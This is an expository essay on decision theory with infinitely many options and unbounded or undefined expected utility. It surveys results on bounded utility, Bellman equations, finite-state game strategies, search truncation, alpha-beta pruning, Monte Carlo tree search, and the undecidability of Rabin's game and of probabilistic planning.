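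Arntzenius and colleagues propose that Eve bind herself, if she can, to a plan she can't reconsider. She is then in the same position as if she had chosen all her pieces at once. If she can't bind herself, and is certain that her present choice won't influence her later ones, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They blame the disaster on her inability to bind herself, not on irrationality.

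To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve but cannot affect what the others recommend, so recommending piece 37 can only help her. The same is true for every other adviser.

The binding must also be extremely reliable. If Eve tries to refuse every piece but has an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each one anyway, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to Jamie Dreier.

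Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle behind this defence, that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. He argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. Supporters of UDT should be wary of it too, because it would excuse an agent for refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent that reasons from what it now knows refuses, but it would pay if it had bound itself before the coin toss.

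Eve could also satisfice, which means setting a standard for what is good enough and stopping when she meets it. With the numbers above, she gives up at most 0.01 if she sets a standard of 10.99. In the largest-number contest there is no comparable reason to prefer one standard to another, because a contestant who stops at a million gives up just as much as one who stops at ten. Even after Eve meets her standard, she will be tempted to go on because another piece would still be an improvement, so she has to treat the standard as final.

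One could also deny that rationality always permits some option. If it is irrational to choose an option while knowing that a better one is available, then every entry in the largest-number contest is irrational. This preserves the demand for the best option, but it is useless as advice, since naming 1 and naming a trillion are both irrational. The ranking that Arntzenius and colleagues fall back on is more useful because it lets us say that one contestant did better than another, which is probably enough for Nesov's defence. But it doesn't identify a choice that an agent ought to make.

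### Expected utilities that don't exist

A ranking of this kind requires each option to have a value. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) describes a gamble that has no expected utility, called the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
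|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

Added in this order, the numbers in the last column approach the natural logarithm of 2, or ln 2, which is about 0.693. But the total changes if each positive term comes before two negative ones. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust shows how, by grouping the terms of the new series like this:

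(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + …

= 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …

= ½ × (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

The last bracket contains the original series, so the new total is half of ln 2, or about 0.347. Every term still appears exactly once.

Reordering the terms can produce any total, because the positive terms add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. To reach a total of 1, for example, one adds positive terms until the sum passes 1, then negative terms until it falls below 1, and so on. The sum begins 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 − 1/4, and because the terms shrink towards zero, the overshoots shrink towards zero too. *A Puzzle About Sums* states the general result, Riemann's rearrangement theorem, which applies to any series that converges but would diverge if all its terms were made positive.

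Expected utility is a sum over outcomes, but the formula doesn't specify the order in which to add them. Listing the outcomes in a different order wouldn't change the coin or the payoffs, so it is hard to see why it should change what the game is worth, though one could still insist on following the order of the tosses.

Some comparisons are still possible. If a second game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game on every outcome, it is obviously better, even though neither game has an expected utility. Comparing the Pasadena game with a sure gain of 0.5 is much harder, because the game's value can come out above or below 0.5 depending on the order in which its terms are added.

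If an agent thinks an option has even a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the Pasadena game, that option has no defined expected utility, because the sum of the series still depends on the order of its terms after each is multiplied by a billionth. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for the total value of humanity's future that also has no defined expected value. If so, a moral theory that ranks options only by expected total value implies that no real option is ever better than another.

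The sum in the Pasadena game converges in some orders, but Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that in other problems it never converges. The agent in his proof considers every world that a program could generate, and gives more probability to worlds with shorter programs, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. De Blanc showed that for such an agent with a computable utility function, expected utility converges if and only if that function is bounded, meaning that every outcome's utility lies within some fixed range.

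The proof uses a relative of the busy beaver function. Each extra bit in a world's program roughly halves the world's probability. But among the programs of n bits that stop and print a number, one prints the largest. A slightly longer program can run that one, search for an experience whose utility is at least as large as the number, and give the agent that experience. The search succeeds because the utility function is computable and has no upper limit. As n grows, the utilities of these worlds increase much faster than their probabilities shrink, so their contributions to the expected utility sum grow without limit. The sum therefore cannot converge, whatever order its terms are added in, because the terms don't shrink towards zero.

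de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, concludes that an agent of this kind has no way to choose between policies by their expected utility. This theorem covers utility functions that depend only on what the agent perceives. It doesn't apply directly to UDT, whose utility function takes execution histories, and whose mathematical intuition need not follow Solomonoff's rule. De Blanc notes that with other kinds of utility function, the answer depends on the details. But anyone who wants UDT to cover every mathematical structure, as Dai suggested, needs some reason to think that the sums will converge.

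### What bounded utility repairs and what it costs

De Blanc suggests several remedies. The agent could consider fewer possible worlds, or it could have an uncomputable utility function, which no program could evaluate in general. He thinks the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function. If every utility lies between −1 and 1, the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. The sum then converges to the same total whatever order the terms are added in.

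In the Pasadena game, limiting gains and losses to 1,000 gives an expected utility of about 0.69. Raising the limit on gains to 1,000,000 while keeping the limit on losses at 1,000 gives about 0.96. Bounds are fine if they reflect what the agent cares about, but if someone imposes them only to make the sum converge, the answer depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

Bounding utility also rules out some preferences that seem reasonable. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Methuselah would turn down a certain dollar for any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. This preference requires unbounded utility. A bounded utility function can also make an agent surprisingly cautious. If a life of n years has utility 1 − 1/n, someone certain to live for 1,000 years would refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of a longer life, however long, and a 1% chance of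 living for only one year.

Unbounded utility has the opposite problem. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises Robert Aumann's argument that, if utility had no upper limit, then however small the chance of winning a lottery, some prize would make the lottery preferable to a long and happy life. Aumann takes this as a reason to think utility is bounded. Methuselah's preference for a tiny chance of extra years is similar, but giving up a dollar for such a chance seems much more sensible than giving up a good life.

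There is also a betting argument for bounded utility, which Arntzenius and colleagues take from Vann McGee. Ivan will toss a coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill an endless list of bets. Bet 1 pays $3 if tails comes on toss 1 and costs $1 if it never comes. Bet 2 costs $4 if tails comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 costs $10 if tails comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it comes on toss 3, and so on. Each bet is worth taking on its own, and the first n together have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars. But if Bill takes them all, he is certain to lose a dollar. Whenever tails comes, he wins one bet and loses $1 more than that on the next, and if tails never comes, he loses $1 on bet 1.

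This trap works only if dollars can add utility without limit. Arntzenius and colleagues still treat bounded utility as a last resort, because they think Bill has the same problem as Eve. No number of bets is best for him, and even if each bet is worth taking, it doesn't follow that he should take them all.

Eve's problem also shows that bounded utility doesn't guarantee a best option. Her utilities never exceed 11, so all her plans have defined values, but she has no best plan, and Satan's argument for taking each piece still applies.

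## When can a finite search solve an infinite problem, exactly or closely?

Nesov's other two claims are that an agent can sometimes remove the infinities from an infinite problem, and can almost always find a finite approximation that gets better with more resources. Both claims are easiest to test on a kind of problem mathematicians have studied since the 1950s, in which an agent collects rewards forever but gives less weight to later ones.

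### When the future repeats itself

Suppose a workshop has one machine, which is either fresh or worn. Running a fresh machine for a day earns 1 and leaves it worn. The owner can run a worn machine, which earns 0.4 and leaves it worn, or service it, which earns nothing that day but makes it fresh. The owner values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 times the same reward today, a reward the day after at 0.81 times, and so on. The discount factor, g, is 0.9.

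Every day that starts with a worn machine brings another choice, so the owner has infinitely many plans. But a worn machine offers the same prospects on day 1,000 as on day 1. Let F be the value, under the best plan, of starting a day with a fresh machine, and W the value of starting it with a worn one. Then

F = 1 + 0.9W

W = the larger of 0.4 + 0.9W (run it) and 0.9F (service it)

If running a worn machine is best, W is 4 and F is 4.6. But servicing would then be worth 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.14, which is more than 4, so running can't be best. If servicing is best, F is 100/19, or about 5.26, and W is 90/19, or about 4.74. Running the worn machine for one more day before servicing it would be worth 4.66, which is less than 4.74, so these values are consistent. The owner should therefore service the machine whenever it is worn, and algebra gives this answer exactly even though there are infinitely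 many possible plans.

These are Bellman equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In general, the value of a state s is

V(s) = the maximum, over every action, of its expected reward in s + g × the expected value of the next state

Mathematicians call this a fixed-point equation because putting the right values into the right-hand side gives the same values back. As Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, putting in estimates that are wrong by at most e gives results that are wrong by at most g × e. The equation therefore has only one solution, since applying it to two different solutions would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible. Applying the equation repeatedly to any starting guess brings the guess closer to that solution. With g at 0.9, fifty rounds reduce the error to at most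 about 0.5% of its original size.

The procedure above, trying a policy and then checking whether another action would do better, is a small case of a method Ronald Howard published in 1960. The method must stop because each change improves the policy and only finitely many policies assign one action to each state. David Blackwell proved in the 1960s that, in problems of this kind, policies that also use earlier states and actions do no better than the best of these.

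A finite search can solve an infinite problem if the agent keeps returning to the same finite set of states and knows what each action does. Such a problem is a known Markov decision process with finitely many states. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note that efficient methods exist for solving a known process exactly, but not for one that the agent doesn't know or can only partly observe. "Efficient" is also relative to the number of states, and thirty yes-or-no facts about a machine already give over a billion of them.

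UDT's inputs make this worse, because an agent that keeps forming memories never receives the same input twice. It can use a Bellman equation only if it can show that most of its memories don't affect what it should do.

### Endless games with a finite strategy

Some endless problems have no rewards to add up, only a condition that the whole course of events must meet, such as that everyone who calls a lift eventually gets one. According to *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2025), the logician Alonzo Church asked in 1957 how to turn such a condition into a procedure with finite memory that satisfies it.

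Büchi and Landweber (1969) gave the answer in *Solving sequential conditions by finite-state strategies*. An early version, their 1967 technical report, also states the result in terms of games. Two players take turns forever, each choosing from a finite set of moves. A device with finitely many internal states reads the moves, and the winner depends only on which of these states occur infinitely often. In every such game, one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other player does, and a finite automaton, a machine with fixed, limited memory, can carry it out.

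Rabinovich (2009), in *The Church Problem for Countable Ordinals*, separates the theorem into four parts:

- One of the players has a winning strategy.
- An algorithm can determine which player that is.
- The winner has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory.
- An algorithm can construct that strategy.

The theorem therefore gives both the value of the game and a strategy that attains it. In an example from Wolfgang Thomas's lecture slides, a player moving around a small map has to visit places 2 and 6 again and again, and wins by alternating between going to place 2 and going to place 7 each time they are at place 1. The game never ends, but the player only has to remember which of the two they chose last time.

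A condition can also be impossible to guarantee even though it can always be met in hindsight. Suppose both players say 0 or 1 in each round, and the second player wins if its first answer is 1 exactly when the first player says 1 at some point in the game. Every complete sequence of moves by the first player has a correct first answer, but the second player has to give it before seeing the rest of the sequence. The first player wins by saying 0 in the first round, then saying 0 forever if the second player answered 1, or 1 in the next round if it answered 0.

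The method requires a huge amount of computation. Church's conditions are normally written in a logic that can refer to sets of moments in time. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* reports that translating this logic into an automaton has non-elementary complexity, which means that no tower of powers of fixed height bounds how fast the required computation grows with the length of the condition. For linear temporal logic, a more restricted language for statements such as "every request is eventually granted", the growth is doubly exponential. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds 10³⁰⁰ when n is 10.

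Finite strategies also have a limit in principle. Set theorists can define games that continue after infinitely many rounds. Rabinovich proves that in games of any countable length, one player has a winning strategy, and we can compute which player. But for every length beyond a certain point, there is a game whose winner has no winning strategy that the logic can define. We can then know who wins without having a strategy to follow, as in Shannon's version of chess with passing.

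### Cutting off the future

An agent that can't find a repeating pattern can still look H steps ahead and ignore everything after that. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards it ignores are worth at most

gᴴ + gᴴ⁺¹ + gᴴ⁺² + … = gᴴ/(1 − g)

Let P be the plan with the highest total over the first H steps, and let Q be any other plan. Q's total over those steps is no higher than P's. Later steps add at most gᴴ/(1 − g) to Q's total and at least 0 to P's. An agent that follows P for the first H steps therefore loses at most gᴴ/(1 − g) compared with the best plan, whatever it does afterwards.

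An agent willing to lose 0.01 needs to look 66 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, and 917 steps ahead with a factor of 0.99. The number of possible futures grows much faster than the search depth. If the agent has two actions and two possible observations at each step, each step multiplies the number of branches by four. A search of 66 steps then has about 5 × 10³⁹ branches, and one of 917 steps has about 10⁵⁵².

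Chess programs don't follow one long plan. They search, make one move, and search again from the new position. If such an agent counts nothing beyond its horizon and no reward is negative, its loss is still at most gᴴ/(1 − g), because each new search can only add to what the previous one promised. Like Shannon's program, though, most real ones put an estimated value on the positions where the search stops. A bad estimate can make a poor action look better and a good action look worse, and this can happen again at every step. If the estimates can be wrong by as much as 1/(1 − g), which is the most that an entire future can be worth, the limit on the loss rises to

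2gᴴ/(1 − g)²

Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 then takes a search of 94 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, and 1,444 steps with 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9, estimates that are ten times as accurate shorten the search by about 22 steps. If each step has four branches, this reduces the number of branches by a factor of about 10¹³.

For problems that meet these conditions, Nesov's claim about approximation holds in its strong sense. With enough computation, the agent can get as close as it likes to the best value, and it can calculate in advance how much computation it needs. The same argument works whenever the agent knows a bound on how much events after step H can change its utility, and knows that this bound shrinks to zero as H grows, even without discounting.

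The EverBetter wine problem doesn't meet this condition. A plan to open the bottle on day 1,001 and a plan never to open it are identical for the first 1,000 days, but the first is worth nearly 1 and the second is worth 0. UDT doesn't guarantee the condition, because its utility function can assign any value to an infinite execution history.

### Being right before being able to prove it

The truncation bound covers the worst case, so a search often finds the right answer long before the bound guarantees it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent must choose between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 at every step. Option B gives nothing at the first step and 1.2 at every later step. Over the whole future, A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and B is worth 0.9 × 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 10.8, so B is better.

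An agent that looks H steps ahead calculates a total of 10 − 10 × 0.9ᴴ for A and 10.8 − 12 × 0.9ᴴ for B. B has the higher total once 0.9ᴴ is below 0.4, which first happens at H = 9.

Suppose the agent knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.2, and can't see beyond its horizon. Past that point, A's rewards could all be 1.2 and B's could all be 0. So the agent can prove that B is better only if B's total so far exceeds the highest total A could still reach.

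| Steps ahead | A so far | B so far | Most A could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 11.80 |
| 8 | 5.70 | 5.63 | 10.86 |
| 9 | 6.13 | 6.15 | 10.77 |
| 27 | 9.42 | 10.10 | 10.12 |
| 28 | 9.48 | 10.17 | 10.10 |

The proof first succeeds at 28 steps. From 9 to 27 steps, the agent would choose correctly but could not prove it. In a search with four branches per step, going from 9 steps to 28 would multiply the work by about 270 billion.

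The agent can't stop just because the totals favour the correct answer at 9 steps, since at 8 steps they favoured A just as convincingly. It could stop early if it knew more about the problem. For example, an agent that knows A will always give a reward of 1 can find A's total by solving A = 1 + 0.9A, without searching.

If the options were closer in value, the proof would take longer, and if they were exactly equal, no finite horizon would prove that they were. An agent that only needs to be within 0.01 of the best can take either option when they are that close. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, find the same difference between exact and approximate solutions in a much broader class of problems. When the agent knows its environment and a program can compute how that environment behaves, a program can also compute an epsilon-optimal policy. For an exactly optimal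 policy, they show only that a program can produce guesses that converge to it, because the program may never determine whether two actions are tied.

### Searching less of the tree

A search doesn't always have to visit every branch. Checkers programs skip lines of play that can't affect the result, and the standard method in games without chance is alpha-beta pruning. The program tracks the best result each player can already secure, and abandons a position once it is clear that one of them would avoid it.

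The invented chess position from earlier had three moves for White and three replies to each. Move A had the results +1, 0 and +1, so it is worth 0. Suppose the program looks next at Black's replies to C, and the first gives 0. C can't be worth more than 0, so it can't improve on A, and the program skips the other two replies. If it then looks first at the reply to B that gives −1, it can skip the other two replies to B as well. It has then found the value of the position from five of the nine results. It would have needed seven if it had examined B's replies in their original order.

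Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published the classic analysis of the method in 1975. If every position has b moves and the search looks d moves ahead, where d is even, the program has to examine at least 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions, compared with bᵈ in a full search. To prove that White can get at least a certain value, the program has to check one good move for White at each turn and all of Black's replies, which makes b^(d/2) final positions. To prove that White can't get more, it has to check all of White's moves and one good reply to each, which makes another b^(d/2). The two sets share one position, so the total is 2b^(d/2) − 1.

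With 30 moves per position, an alpha-beta search six moves deep examines as few as 53,999 final positions instead of 729 million, and it returns exactly the same value as a full search. The saving depends on looking at good moves first, and with the worst ordering there is none. Even the best ordering only roughly doubles the depth that a program can reach, and would reduce Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations to about 10⁶⁰.

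When chance affects what follows an action, a search also has to average over the possible outcomes, and there may be infinitely many. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng dealt with this by sparse sampling, which replaces the full average with a small random sample. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the method as a recursion. To judge an action with d steps to go, the program uses a simulator to draw C possible next states and computes

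immediate reward + g × the average value of the C sampled states with d − 1 steps to go

The value of each sampled state is the value of its best action. The program finds that action in the same way, repeating the process until no steps remain.

*Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search* (2013) points out that the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2013) extends the method to games and notes that it applies even if there are infinitely many states. Sampling can therefore let a finite search handle infinitely many states with only a small error.

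Even with sampling, the search grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose there are two actions, each with a million possible outcomes, and the program draws 100 samples for each. A search of three steps has 8 million branches instead of 8 × 10¹⁸, but a search of 66 steps still has about 10¹⁵². In the earlier example, where each action led to one of only two observations, drawing 100 samples would make the search much larger than listing every branch.

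According to *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026), Kearns and colleagues showed that any planner with only a black-box simulator, whose outcomes it can sample but whose workings it can't inspect, needs computation that grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. The paper proposes a planner for continuous problems that shares one set of sampled states among all branches at the same depth, so the total number of sampled states grows in proportion to the depth rather than exponentially.

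### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort unevenly. It simulates one run after another from the current position, and uses the results so far to decide which branches to explore next. In the best-known version, UCT, the program gives each action a score and tries the one with the highest:

average result so far + √(2 × ln(visits to this position) / times the action has been tried)

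The second part is a bonus for actions the program has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.46, so it tries the second move again, in case its lower average was due to bad luck.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári argued in 2006 that UCT's estimates converge to the best value, but Shah and colleagues found that the proof was incomplete. The logarithm in UCT's exploration bonus comes from problems in which repeated trials of an action are independent, like spins of a slot machine. In a tree, the result of trying a move depends on the program's choices further down, which change as it learns. The averages are therefore less stable than Kocsis and Szepesvári assumed.

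Shah and colleagues repaired the method by using a larger bonus, proportional to the fourth root of the number of visits divided by the square root of the number of tries. If the estimates at the ends of the tree are wrong by at most e, then after n runs the expected error is at most

gᴴ × e + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n

The first term is the error from cutting off the future, and the second is the error from sampling. Their proof assumes that each action has a definite result. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended its underlying analysis to actions with random results. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for agents that account for risk, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives a rate for continuous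 problems with random transitions.

These theorems guarantee that the search eventually converges, but this can take a very long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) describes a path on which an agent can leave or go on at each point. If the path has 25 points, the reward for leaving is 0.96 at the first, 0.92 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. The reward for going on all 25 times is 1. Going on looks like a mistake in every early run, so the program spends nearly all its runs on leaving.

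Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the original proofs and calculated that one version of the search needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ runs to find the reward of 1. This version uses the same bonus as the repaired method of Shah and colleagues, apart from a constant factor, so a search can converge and still be hopelessly slow. The original UCT bonus does even worse as the path gets longer. Orseau and Munos estimate that the kind of search used in AlphaGo and its successors needs more than 10²⁰⁰ runs on a path of 20 points, assuming that its neural network doesn't favour either action. A simple search that tries every branch in turn would need only about 34 million steps for the 25-point path.

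The example is artificial. Orseau and Munos point out that a program could avoid their bounds by not revisiting lines of play it has already finished, although they also describe an infinite version of the tree in which this wouldn't help. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that worst-case results don't explain why UCT plays Go well with the limited number of runs it has time for. A plausible explanation is that good moves in Go seldom follow a long series of moves that look worse and worse, but an agent facing an unfamiliar problem can't count on that.

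### When even a rough answer is hard

Settling for a good option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the computation a search needs. Ortega and colleagues observe that an agent can tell whether an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, but needs to know about all the others to tell whether it is the best. If one policy in a hundred is good enough, an agent that tries 459 policies at random has a 99% chance of finding one, whether there are a million policies or 2¹⁰²⁴. But this works only if good policies are common, and in Dai's urn problem they are extremely rare.

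To judge how good an option is, the agent may also need to work out a probability, and even a rough estimate can be hard to compute. A Bayesian network, a standard way to describe uncertain events, gives each event a table of probabilities that depend on a few other events. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities in such networks is, in general, as hard as some well-known difficult puzzles.

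An example shows why. Take any logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false. Deciding whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Now toss one coin for each variable, with heads for true, and then toss a red coin and ten blue ones. A light comes on in either of two cases:

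- The red coin lands heads, and the other n coins make the formula true.
- The red coin lands tails, and all the other coins, including the blue ones, land heads.

Suppose the light is on and we want the probability that the red coin landed heads. If no assignment makes the formula true, the probability is 0. If at least one does, the first case is at least 1,024 times as likely as the second, because the second also needs ten blue heads, so the probability is above 0.999. A program that could estimate this probability to within 0.49 would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so a fast method guaranteed to do even slightly better than this useless answer would be a breakthrough.

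Sampling fails here because the light rarely comes on. With 100 variables and one assignment that works, it would come on about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ simulations. Without the information about the light, sampling would be easy, since 10,000 simulated tosses estimate the chance that a coin lands heads to within about 0.01.

Some psychologists model human thought as Bayesian inference, and answer the objection that exact inference is intractable by proposing that the brain approximates it. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that this answer doesn't help by itself, because the approximation can be intractable too. Anyone who proposes it also has to say which restricted kinds of problem the brain faces and show that those are tractable. Nesov's "almost always" needs the same kind of support.

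UDT seems to avoid this trap, because it scores policies without conditioning on what the agent has observed. If utilities are bounded and the agent can simulate its possible worlds, it can estimate any policy's score by sampling. But without conditioning, an approximate answer is less useful. Unless a predictor such as Omega is involved, what a policy prescribes for a very improbable input hardly affects its score. An input that contains an agent's entire memory is likely to be extremely improbable in advance. A policy can therefore score within 0.01 of the best and still prescribe the worst possible action for the input the agent actually receives.

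## When is the best decision beyond any program's reach?

A full search of chess would take impractically long, but it would eventually find the best move. For some decisions, no program can find the best option, however long it runs. The simplest example is a game that ends after three moves.

### Rabin's game

Michael Rabin published the game in 1957. As Suppes (1958) explains in *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, it involves no chance, and neither player has hidden information. It uses a program, known to both players, that prints an endless list of positive whole numbers. The first player chooses a positive whole number a. The second player sees a and chooses b. The first player sees b and chooses c. If the number in place c on the list is a + b, the first player wins. Otherwise the second player wins.

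The second player therefore needs a + b to be a number that never appears on the list. If infinitely many numbers are missing, then whatever a is, some missing number is larger than a, and the second player can choose b so that a + b equals that number. So the second player has a winning strategy.

Whether a program can carry out that strategy depends on the list. Rabin used a list of the members of what the logician Emil Post had called a simple set. A set of numbers is simple if it meets three conditions:

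- A program can list its members.
- Infinitely many numbers are missing from it.
- No program can list infinitely many of the missing numbers without also printing a member.

Post built such a set in 1944. His construction numbers all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and runs them side by side, giving each a little more time in turn. When program n first prints a number above 2n, that number goes into the set. If program n prints infinitely many different numbers, it eventually prints one above 2n, so at least one of its numbers is in the set and the program can't be listing only missing numbers. Yet for every n, more than half of the numbers from 1 to 2n are missing, because only programs 1 to n − 1 can add a number that small, and each adds at most one.

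Suppose a program could calculate a winning b from any a. We could run it on a = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print a + b each time. Every sum is larger than a, so the sums include infinitely many different numbers. Each b wins, so none of these numbers is in the set. But no program can print an infinite list of numbers that are all missing from the set, so no program can calculate a winning b for every a.

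A winning reply is defined as exactly as the best move in chess, but unlike in chess, a faster computer would never be enough. To confirm that a sum is safe by checking the list, the second player would have to read the entire list, which never ends.

Programs can answer some questions about games with infinitely many possible moves. *Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey, reports that a program can decide whether White can force mate within n moves on an infinite chessboard with finitely many pieces. At the time, nobody knew whether a program could decide if White can force mate with no limit on the number of moves. The survey also describes a one-move game in which no program can always tell who has a winning strategy. One player chooses a number x and wins if a given computer program stops within x steps. That player can win if and only if the program eventually stops, and Turing proved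 that no program can decide this in every case.

The second player may do much better if they only need to win nearly every time. Suppose we change Post's rule so that program n has to print a number above 1,000n. Then at most about one number in a thousand is in the set. If the second player picks the sum at random from a range far longer than a, they will win at least about 99.9% of the time. But other simple sets have so few gaps that a random pick from a long range would almost always lose.

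According to Suppes, Rabin showed that if the game is repeated and the second player always uses the same program, the first player can discover how to beat it after finitely many games. One way is to try a = 1, 2, 3 and so on, note the sums, and keep printing the list until one of them appears. One must eventually appear, since otherwise the second player's program would produce infinitely many numbers missing from the list. The first player then chooses the a that gave that sum again and names the sum's place on the list.

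### Planning without seeing the state

Rabin's game needs an unlimited supply of moves, but a planning problem with only two actions and finitely many states can also be impossible for any program to solve if the agent can't see which state it is in. The workshop owner could solve an endless problem with algebra because they could see whether the machine was worn. If they couldn't, they would have to act on the probability that it was worn, which can take infinitely many values.

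In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) considered agents that have only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed limit on the number of steps. They proved that the basic problem, whether some plan is likely enough to succeed, is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case.

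The proof builds on an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that move between them at random as they read a string of symbols. If each symbol is an action, the string is a plan for an agent that observes nothing. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that no program can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) shows that the problem remains undecidable with only two actions, even if every probability in the machine's rules is 0, ½ or 1. It is also undecidable for a single fixed machine with 11 states and 53 actions when only the starting probabilities vary.

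No program can always find even an approximate answer. Rote describes machines for which either some plan succeeds more than 99% of the time or every plan succeeds less than 1% of the time, and no program can always tell which. So no program can always estimate the best chance of success to within 0.49. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) draw the same conclusion about the highest average reward per step that an agent can get, in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

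Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched a proof in 1989 that shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns the question of whether a computer program stops into a planning problem. The agent's actions spell out a record of the program's run up to the point where it stops, and the environment checks the record. If the program stops, a correct record exists, so some plan works, but if it never stops, every record contains an error.

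The environment has too few states to store long numbers, but it can compare them by tossing coins, an idea that Rote traces to Rūsiņš Freivalds. It can run four tests to check whether two counts, i and j, are equal. The first tosses two coins for every unit of i, and the second tosses two for every unit of j. The third and fourth each toss one coin for every unit of i and one for every unit of j. A test succeeds if all its coins land heads, so the environment only has to record, for each test, whether any coin has landed tails.

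| Counts | First two tests, chances added | Last two tests, chances added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1/64 + 1/64 = 8/256 | 1/64 + 1/64 = 8/256 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/64 + 1/256 = 5/256 | 1/128 + 1/128 = 4/256 |

If the counts match, the two pairs of tests succeed equally often. If they differ, the first pair succeeds at least 1.25 times as often as the second. Successes are rare when the counts are large, so the agent has to write out its record many times before the environment can reliably determine whether the counts match.

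The shortest good enough plan can be enormously long, and no program can always calculate a limit on its length. With such a limit, an agent could test every plan up to that length and learn whether a good enough one exists. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that a search will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

The problem becomes decidable if the agent has no memory, because an agent whose action can depend only on its current observation has finitely many policies to compare. Lusena and colleagues show that deciding whether one of these policies is good enough is still NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the satisfiability problem.

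Discounting also helps, because it makes very long plans nearly worthless. The truncation bound applies whether or not the agent can see the state, so a finite search can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best. The agent can also measure its progress. Suppose that looking one step further ahead changes the best value by at most e, whatever the agent believes about the hidden state. According to *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), the remaining error is then at most

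g × e/(1 − g)

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that wants to be within 0.01 can stop when the change falls below about 0.0011.

Exact questions remain undecidable even with discounting. Madani and colleagues prove that no program can always decide whether some policy reaches a required value. The obstacle is similar to the one with tied options. If the best value is exactly 5, a program can't determine by looking further ahead whether it is higher. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* states that finding near-optimal solutions is also undecidable with discounting. This can't be right when the agent knows the probabilities and the rewards are bounded, because a program can then find a near-optimal solution by truncation. The 2003 paper by Madani and colleagues claims its approximation results only for problems without discounting.

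### Computable, limit computable and beyond

Some quantities that no program can compute are still limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer. One example is whether a given program ever stops. The guessing program first guesses that the given program never stops, then runs it and changes the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but if it hasn't changed yet, nobody can be sure that it won't.

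The second player's winning reply in Rabin's game is also limit computable. Suppose a is 10. The second player starts by aiming for a sum of 11 and prints the list. Whenever the target appears, they switch to the smallest number above 10 that hasn't appeared yet. Some number above 10 never appears, so the target changes only finitely often and ends at a winning sum. The second player could have that sum for years without knowing it was right, like a busy beaver contestant with the winning five-state machine.

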